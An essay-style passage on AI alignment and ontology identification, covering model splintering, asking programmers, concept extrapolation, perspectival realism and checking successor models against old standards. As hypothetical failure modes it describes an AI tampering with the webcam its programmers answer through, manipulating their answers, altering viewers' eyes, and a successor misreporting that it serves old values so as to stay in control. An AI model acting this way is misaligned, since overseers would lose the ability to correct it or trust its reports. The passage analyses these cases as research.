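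LessWrong gives loss of faith in God as a clear example of a human ontological crisis, but Dai regards it as a mild one at most, because an ontology without gods is just an ontology with gods in which the number of gods is zero. Moving from an ontology of people to one of particles is a much larger change.

Another reader of Dai's essay argued that learning something isn't real is a harder problem for an agent's values than learning it isn't fundamental. If pain is real, we should in principle be able to describe it in terms of particles and restate a concern about pain in the same terms. We can't do this for ghosts, because they don't exist. So how much an ontology changes is a poor guide to how much trouble the change causes for values.

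### Extending a concept when it splits

Armstrong calls it "model splintering" when a concept that worked in one model breaks down in the next. Honor, for example, once seemed to be a single thing but now looks like a loose collection that includes reputation, integrity, chastity and revenge. If Homer had programmed an AI to increase people's honor, it would be hard to say what the AI should do today.

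Armstrong expects happiness to splinter too. We can already say that a being doesn't have to be made of carbon to be happy. But nobody can say whether someone without a continuous sense of identity could be happy, and Armstrong thinks people will have to choose an answer rather than discover one. Some answers are still clearly worse than others. For instance, statues of happy people shouldn't count as happy.

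He concentrates on each change of model as it comes, without first looking for a perfect moral theory. Wherever the old model applied, the new reward should agree with the old one, carried over by a map between the models as in de Blanc's method. Many rewards can meet this condition. If the simple, natural ones disagree about new situations, the reward has splintered, and the AI should act cautiously or ask for guidance.

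Strictly speaking, this doesn't cover ghosts, because no state of a ghost-free model corresponds to a happy ghost. But the AI could still look at what used to go together with the ghosts' supposed happiness. Suppose the person thought their ancestors were happy when the family tended their graves and kept its promises. In ordinary life the family did both, so either could be the natural replacement:

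| | Score if graves matter | Score if promises matter | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tend the grave and keep the promise | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Break the promise to pay for the grave | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the promise and neglect the grave | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A cautious AI that goes by the lower score will choose the first option if it can. If only the other two are available, the scores are tied, so it should ask the person.

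Armstrong also separates preferences that people have but haven't fully expressed from preferences that aren't settled yet. More feedback helps with the first kind but isn't enough for the second, where the AI needs some way to resolve the ambiguity. Any such method depends on the AI noticing that a concept has split, and no known measure of uncertainty can guarantee that it always will.

### Asking the programmers

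When an AI isn't sure what a word in its goal refers to, Arbital recommends that it ask its programmers instead of averaging the possible meanings, especially if those meanings favor different plans. The programmers can probably agree on an answer to a short question like "Does carbon-14 count?"

But the AI has to know who its programmers are. If its goal describes them as people made of carbon atoms, a change in its model of physics could make them as hard to identify as diamonds. The designers could define them by a channel, such as whatever appears on a certain webcam. But then the AI could put its own answers in front of the camera, which is the same weakness that goals about observations have. If the designers use a broader definition, so that the AI can still find the programmers after someone replaces the webcam, they have to solve the ontology identification problem for "programmer".

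Arbital suggests identifying the programmers as the agents that caused the AI's code. This description doesn't mention atoms, so it might still work if the AI adopts a new physics, though it would still need to exclude the programmers' teachers and employers. Christiano's reply, that the AI can relearn a word the way it first learned it, also seems stronger for programmers than for ghosts, because programmers still exist under the new physics and can keep talking to the AI.

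An AI that asks its programmers questions might also try to influence their answers, for example by encouraging them to accept carbon-14 if that were easier to obtain. Arbital describes a hoped-for design in which the AI treats the boundaries of its concepts as a historical fact that its actions can't change. The programmers' answers would then be evidence about where the boundary already was. But if they had never considered carbon-14, there may have been no boundary there until someone asked.

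### Could a machine make these judgments automatically?

Some alignment researchers have argued that no automatic method can learn from a finite set of narrow examples, such as cases that people find easy, and then reliably extend people's concepts beyond them. They say this would require information about people's values that the examples don't contain.

They imagine a question with objective answers, such as whether a diamond is in a vault. People answer it for an easy set of cases, *E*<sub>0</sub>. The method then searches the internal calculations of a predictive model for a rule that answers the question in other cases. The rule has to meet two requirements:

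1. It never says yes when the true answer is no.
2. It says yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

Because every new "yes" is correct, the researchers can add those cases to the easy set and run the method again:

$$E_0 \subset E_1 \subset E_2 \subset \cdots$$

If they can always find a predictive model with enough useful information for the next step, the process can settle only where it answers every case correctly. They haven't proved that it would get there. But if it did, it would have to answer cases so strange that people would revise their concepts to suit their goals, and the original examples don't reveal those goals. Telling the method to stop before these cases doesn't seem to help, because it would need to know about people's goals to recognize the cases.

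In one thought experiment, a robot surgeon turns a dog into its exact mirror image, molecule by molecule. The dog seems healthy, but it will starve because its body can't use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond would be fine, and so would a dog that had only been moved. A method for telling which of these changes matter seems to need information about what people want from dogs and diamonds.

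One reply is that a concept's true boundary may leave some cases unsettled. If someone takes a diamond apart and puts it back together, there may be no fact about whether the original diamond is in the vault. The method can classify such cases as ambiguous, and a planner can choose only plans that lead to a clear yes. Another reader pointed out that the argument begins with questions that have objective answers and then requires the method to handle questions that don't. If we exclude those cases at the start, the method doesn't need to cover them.

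These replies seem to show that a useful method doesn't have to extend a concept forever. Nor does it have to find the exact point where a concept becomes unclear, since it can err on the side of caution. If it treated both the mirror-image dog and the mirror-image diamond as ambiguous, it would only miss some good plans. But it would never get beyond its examples if it treated every unfamiliar case that way, so it still needs some reason to treat a change of position as harmless. That reason has to come from assumptions its designers built in or from further information about what people want. The researchers describe this part of their argument as informal, and it doesn't rule out a method with better assumptions.

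Caution helps less in the ghost case. A careful method would never answer yes to "Are the ancestors happy?", so a planner that waited for a yes would never act. This would stop the AI from acting foolishly on the ancestors' behalf, but the person would still have to decide whether honesty matters without them.

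## What does perspectival realism imply for stable values?

On Massimi's account in *Perspectival Realism*, a value can outlast the standpoint from which somebody stated it, even if every model describes the world from a standpoint. This is because the justification of a claim depends on a perspective, but its truth does not. The diamond machine's reasons for believing that a vault contains diamond therefore depend on its model, but whether the vault contains diamond does not. When the machine moves from atoms to quantum fields, it needs new evidence that it has succeeded, but what counts as success can stay the same.

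Massimi's account of kinds is less reassuring. People group certain phenomena under the word "diamond" partly for historical reasons, so a value that uses the word depends on that history too. Designers could reduce history's influence by having the agent value things that show a particular lawlike dependency, such as the one between carbon's bonds and a stone's hardness.

Very little work seems to connect perspectival realism with ontology identification. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) comes close by treating incommensurability as the difficulty of mapping between two paradigms, where the map may work fully, partly or not at all. Ruyant devised his four positions on relative facts for debates in physics and the philosophy of science, so their consequences for an agent's values are inferences, not his own claims.

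### What each position means for the diamond machine

Suppose the designers want diamonds partly for their sparkle, which depends on the light and the viewer's eyes as well as on the stone. An absolutist, who thinks there are no relative facts, would tell them to state the machine's values in terms of invariants. They would have to give up sparkle or replace it with something like the refractive index, which measures how strongly a material bends light. But replacing it could change the goal. Diamond has a refractive index of about 2.42 and moissanite about 2.65, so a machine that maximized the index would prefer moissanite.

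*Perspectivism, Concrete and Abstract* describes two versions of absolutism, which would give the machine different instructions when its models disagree about how much diamond there is. In the first, one model is right and the others are wrong, so the machine should find out which one is right. In the second, the disputed part of the models doesn't represent anything, so the machine should ignore the disagreement, as it would ignore the difference between inches and centimeters.

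An epistemic perspectivist would keep sparkle and analyze it as a relation between a stone, a light and a viewer. The machine could use the views it has to reconstruct the whole arrangement *w*, then work out what the designers would see, *π<sub>D</sub>*(*w*). If *U* is the designers' utility function over what they see, the machine can value the arrangement at

$$U(\pi_D(w))$$

A translation exists in principle, because every complete arrangement has one definite value. But the machine may not know enough about the arrangement to calculate that value. For example, suppose a display case has four places for stones, arranged in a square. From the front, you can see whether each column contains a stone, but a stone at the front hides any stone behind it. The same is true of each row when you look from the side. If both columns and both rows look occupied, the case may hold two, three or four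 stones, and seven arrangements fit the two views.

This approach also requires a world model that includes the viewer, which lets the machine meet its goal by changing the viewer. A machine whose goal is stones that sparkle for people could alter people's eyes until ordinary glass sparkles. To prevent this, the designers would have to specify that the stones must sparkle to eyes as they are today.

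For an ontic perspectivist, some relative facts are basic. Suppose a stone's beauty to Alice is one of them, so even a complete absolute description leaves it out. The machine then needs a link between its perspective and hers. Ruyant allows such links to be partial and probabilistic. For example, if the machine knows that Alice finds 90 percent of flawless diamonds beautiful and 20 percent of cloudy ones, it can choose flawless diamonds for her without direct access to what she experiences.

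*Pragmatic realism* suggests what a link might consist of. It considers how different species could know the same world if, as enactivism holds, organisms know the world by acting on it with their particular bodies. It proposes that something is an overlapping feature of two species' realities if members of both would agree about it in practice after enough inquiry. By analogy, people and a machine share the concept of diamond if they would eventually agree in practice about which stones are diamonds. Designers could accept this without asking whether every possible mind would agree. But the agreement would have to come from inquiry, because a persuasive machine could also talk people into accepting moissanite as diamond.

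If diamonds themselves existed only relative to observers, the designers would also have to decide which observers count. Interpretations of quantum mechanics differ on this. QBism gives perspectives only to agents who can have beliefs, while the perspectival modal interpretation gives one to every physical system. If a machine added up the diamonds that exist relative to each observer, it would count six when three observers saw the same two diamonds. It could then raise its total by making more observers, which might take fewer resources than making more diamonds.

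A radical relativist thinks that nobody can know from the new perspective what the old one represented. If that is right, nothing could count as translating the old value correctly, and the designers could only choose a new value to replace it. But a machine, unlike a person who converts to another way of thinking, can keep a copy of its old model and run it. The copy will still predict camera images and estimate how much diamond they show, which gives the machine at least some access to its old perspective.

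Designers can take different positions in different domains. Ruyant notes that someone can be an absolutist in one domain and a relativist in another. A goal such as "make diamonds that Alice finds beautiful" might need an invariant for the diamonds and a link for the beauty.

### Bridge laws and their limits

Pärnpuu arrived at similar distinctions in 2016 from older debates about how one scientific theory reduces to another. Part of the thesis deals with changes of granularity, in which a model becomes more or less detailed. These are easiest to handle when a bridge law ties each old category to a single new one. Let *D*(*x*) mean that *x* is a diamond in the old model, and let *C*(*x*) mean that *x* is a certain arrangement of carbon nuclei and electrons in the new one. The bridge law is

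$$D(x) \leftrightarrow C(x)$$

If this holds in every situation, the number of diamonds in one model always equals the number of these arrangements in the other, so a utility function that counts diamonds carries over exactly.

Bridge laws of this simple kind fail for categories with multiple realizability, meaning that different things at a lower level can produce the same thing at a higher level. For example, a human and a chimpanzee may both be in pain although their brains are in different states. The connection then looks more like

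$$\text{Pain}(x) \leftrightarrow B_1(x) \lor B_2(x) \lor \dots$$

where each *B* is a kind of brain state and the list may have no end. A machine that wants to reduce pain but knows only about *B*<sub>1</sub> will ignore any animal whose pain takes another form. Pärnpuu points out that a machine may not notice that it has this problem. If it knows about only one combination of genes that produces blue eyes, it has no reason to look for others. Behavior can help, since people with different brains react similarly to a burn. But a machine that treated the behavior as the pain might give everyone a paralyzing drug.

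Pärnpuu considers incommensurability the hardest case. The thesis follows Paul Feyerabend, who argued that when one general theory replaces another, their concepts are not logically related. Newton's and Einstein's theories both explain the motion of the planets, but "mass" has a different meaning in each. Pärnpuu concludes that more data and logical analysis wouldn't be enough, and that a machine would need some understanding of the theories themselves.

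Suppose a machine with a Newtonian world model wants to maximize the total mass of its diamonds. In Newton's theory, a stone's mass is the same in every reference frame, and the mass of a pile is the sum of the masses of its stones. No concept in relativity has both properties. Rest mass is the same in every frame but isn't additive, while relativistic mass is additive but increases with speed. If the machine reinterprets "mass" as relativistic mass, it can increase its total by 25 percent by accelerating the stones it already has to 0.6 of the speed of light.

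Feyerabend's claim seems too strong for this example, since both concepts agree closely with Newton's at low speeds. But this agreement doesn't determine which one the machine should value, and the choice matters most when the machine looks for extreme ways to reach its goal. A machine that only counts diamonds avoids the problem. For values, it matters whether the valued concept changed, not how incommensurable the theories are as a whole.

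### Robust phenomena and redundant variables

Massimi's robust phenomena and the redundant variables of the natural latent theorem can each be identified in several independent ways. Diamond seems to do well by both standards, because X-rays, scratch tests and burning a sample all help to identify it.

This resemblance could be useful because a mediator determines anything redundant. If a robust phenomenon met the strict condition for redundancy, a value stated in terms of it would carry over to any model whose latent is a mediator. But Massimi's condition is looser because it lets scientists support an inference by combining several imperfect sources, whereas exact redundancy requires each source to be sufficient on its own.

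The theorem's assumption of agreed predictions is another obstacle. Suppose a jeweler tests stones by eye and with a heat-conductivity probe. The jeweler has never heard of moissanite and thinks every stone that passes both tests is diamond. A mineralogist knows that moissanite can pass them too. If the two tests always agree, the jeweler and the mineralogist can assign the same probability to every pair of results. The theorem then guarantees that the jeweler's concept has a counterpart in the mineralogist's model, but that counterpart is "passes both tests", which includes moissanite.

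An X-ray test would reveal the difference. The jeweler expects every stone to test as diamond, while the mineralogist might expect one in ten to test as moissanite. Once they include this test, they no longer agree about the probabilities, so the theorem no longer applies. A new route that makes a concept more robust can remove the agreement the theorem needs.

Potochnik's doubt about *Perspectival Realism* is that communities able to negotiate may already share much of a perspective. This doubt applies more strongly to the theorem, because different perspectives, such as those of the researchers on aggression, may not even have the same list of observables.

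Robustness has an advantage when a machine does something unusual, such as taping photographs over its cameras, because a robust phenomenon has to hold in circumstances that haven't occurred. According to a review of *Perspectival Realism*, people often express their knowledge of lawlike dependencies as conditionals about what would happen. For example, a real diamond would scratch glass if someone tried it, but a photograph of one wouldn't.

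Designers could use such conditionals to check a concept before building it into a goal. The goal should still be diamonds rather than robust evidence of diamonds, because the machine could influence both the data and the people who interpret them.

### When goals shape concepts

An agent's values depend on the ontology used to state them, but that ontology may also depend on the agent's values. David Danks argues in a chapter of *Understanding Perspectivism* (edited by Massimi and McCoy, 2020) that goals influence which concepts people learn, not only how they use them.

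Several studies have found that people who try to control a changing system learn little about its causal structure, although people whose goal is to learn the structure have no trouble. Many doctors once believed that in congestive heart failure an enlarged heart causes weakness, when in fact the weakness causes the enlargement. The right answer was already available, but the mistake made no practical difference with the treatments of the time. De Benedetto (2024) argues that some theoretical concepts in science are also derived from goals.

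Danks thinks such distortions can be rational. Suppose a machine puts stones shorter than 2 cm in one box and longer ones in another. It gains nothing by recording exact lengths. If its decisions are slightly unreliable, it may even do better to perceive a 1.9 cm stone as 1.5 cm long, because it will then be less likely to choose the wrong box. But if its owner later wants all the stones longer than 1.8 cm, the machine's concepts will no longer be good enough.

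This makes specifying values circular, because a machine's goals shape the concepts used to state them. A machine whose goal depends only on the hardness of diamonds may never learn to distinguish them from other hard stones. Its concept "diamond" will then cover all of these stones, and a goal stated with that concept will give the machine no reason to learn the difference.

The best argument that the circle is vicious is that nothing outside it can correct a mistake. Danks says we have no Archimedean point, meaning no neutral position from which to check whether our theories are true. In another chapter of the same collection, Paul Teller argues that people judge whether a term refers successfully by whether using it succeeds in ways they care about. A machine that did the same would judge its concept of diamond by how well the concept served its goal of making whatever the concept covered.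 It could then reclassify pebbles as diamonds and count the change as a success.

However, Danks holds that the world still constrains which concepts people use. People learn concepts from experience, and for a given set of goals there will usually be only one best set of concepts, or nearly so. They can also judge a perspective by goals other than those it serves. For example, someone who cares about prediction can test a concept that others developed for explanation.

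Brigandt (2010), in *The epistemic goal of a concept*, divides a scientific concept's content into its reference, the inferences it supports and the epistemic goal people pursue with it. Changing the reference or the inferences can be rational if the change serves the goal. Chemists, for instance, use "carbon" partly to explain how substances combine. Defining carbon by its number of protons serves this goal well and includes carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as other carbon isotopes. By this reasoning, designers should record what they wanted diamonds for and let the machine revise its concept of diamond to serve that purpose.

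Designers can also weaken the circle by training the machine's world model to predict before they give the machine any other goal. The machine would then have no incentive to adopt a concept of diamond that made its work easier. This doesn't remove the circle completely, because prediction is itself a goal and a machine with limited memory still has to choose which details to keep.

A made-up calculation shows why a loop that is harmless for science may still be a problem for values. Let *b<sub>n</sub>* be the lowest hardness at which the machine's *n*th model counts a stone as diamond, and let *r* be the cutoff that best fits the data. With each new model, the machine sets

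$$b_{n+1} = k\,b_n + (1-k)\,r + e_n$$

where *k*, between 0 and 1, is the influence of the old cutoff and *e<sub>n</sub>* is a random error. If *k* = 1, the data have no influence and the errors accumulate indefinitely. If *k* = 0.5, an error shrinks to about 3 percent of its original size after five more changes. But the difference between *r* and the cutoff the designers originally chose shrinks just as fast. The world's influence makes the concept stable, but at a cutoff the designers may not want. To preserve their choice, they would have to keep something else fixed, such as the purpose of the concept or the standards they originally used.

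### Judging a new model by the old standards

Massimi's idea that later scientists can check an earlier claim against its original standards suggests a weaker aim than keeping a utility function invariant. Designers could require that an agent, whenever it adopts a new world model, still be able to judge by the old model's standards whether its old values were served. The agent wouldn't have to keep those values. For example, a machine that had decided carbon-14 diamonds were worth less could still report how much diamond it had made by the original standard.

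This works only if the old standards don't depend entirely on the old categories. Pärnpuu imagines someone in the Middle Ages who builds a machine to eradicate disease and gives it a model in which witches cause disease. If the machine measures its success by the amount of disease, it will eventually discover that killing witches doesn't help, whereas if it measured success by the number of witches left, it would have no reason to stop killing them.

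Pärnpuu also proposes using the same test to compare the old and new models when the context changes. Suppose a program that knows only about letters has to imitate human writing. After it learns about punctuation, its texts become more like human ones, and the measure of similarity can stay the same.

An unchanged test can also show that the agent should ignore new information. Pärnpuu gives the example of a machine that drives people to work to help the economy. If it learns astrophysics, it might conclude that a single trip makes no difference to the universe, but the test is the trip's effect on the local economy, which hasn't changed.

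A machine that can assess the old values won't necessarily act on them. The requirement would be most useful as a check before designers hand control to a new version. If the new version failed the check, the old one would stay in charge.

One objection is that the successor would be judging its own case. If its concepts have drifted, its understanding of the old standards may have drifted too. Danks describes research suggesting that people reconstruct past events with the concepts they have now, so their memories can change when their concepts do. Similarly, a successor that had begun to count moissanite as diamond might read "diamond" in the old standards to include moissanite, and conclude that it had served the old values perfectly.

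Designers could respond by keeping the old model as the judge. Its interpretation of its standards wouldn't change, but it would be easier to fool than its successor and might be unable to represent what its successor had made.

Designers could also store samples and test procedures along with the words. A metal cylinder kept near Paris defined the kilogram until 2019, and a collection of reference stones could similarly help define "diamond". A successor would find it harder to reinterpret a stone than a word, but would still have to decide which of the stone's properties mattered.

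Another possibility is that people or machines with different training could check the successor's judgment, since Massimi allows rival perspectives, as well as later ones, to assess a claim. This would help most if they tended to make different mistakes from the successor's.

Today's physicists also use their own concepts to judge what Thomson said about electrons, and a defender of the proposal might add that they manage this problem well enough. But physicists have little to gain from misjudging Thomson, while a machine with the goal of staying in control has a reason to report that it serves the old values well. Its designers therefore need more protection than physicists do.

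Whoever judges should use the original standards and not just those of the previous model, because small changes can add up. If each new model classifies 99 percent of cases as its predecessor did, and the changes fall on cases at random, only about 37 percent of cases will have kept the same classification throughout after 100 new models.
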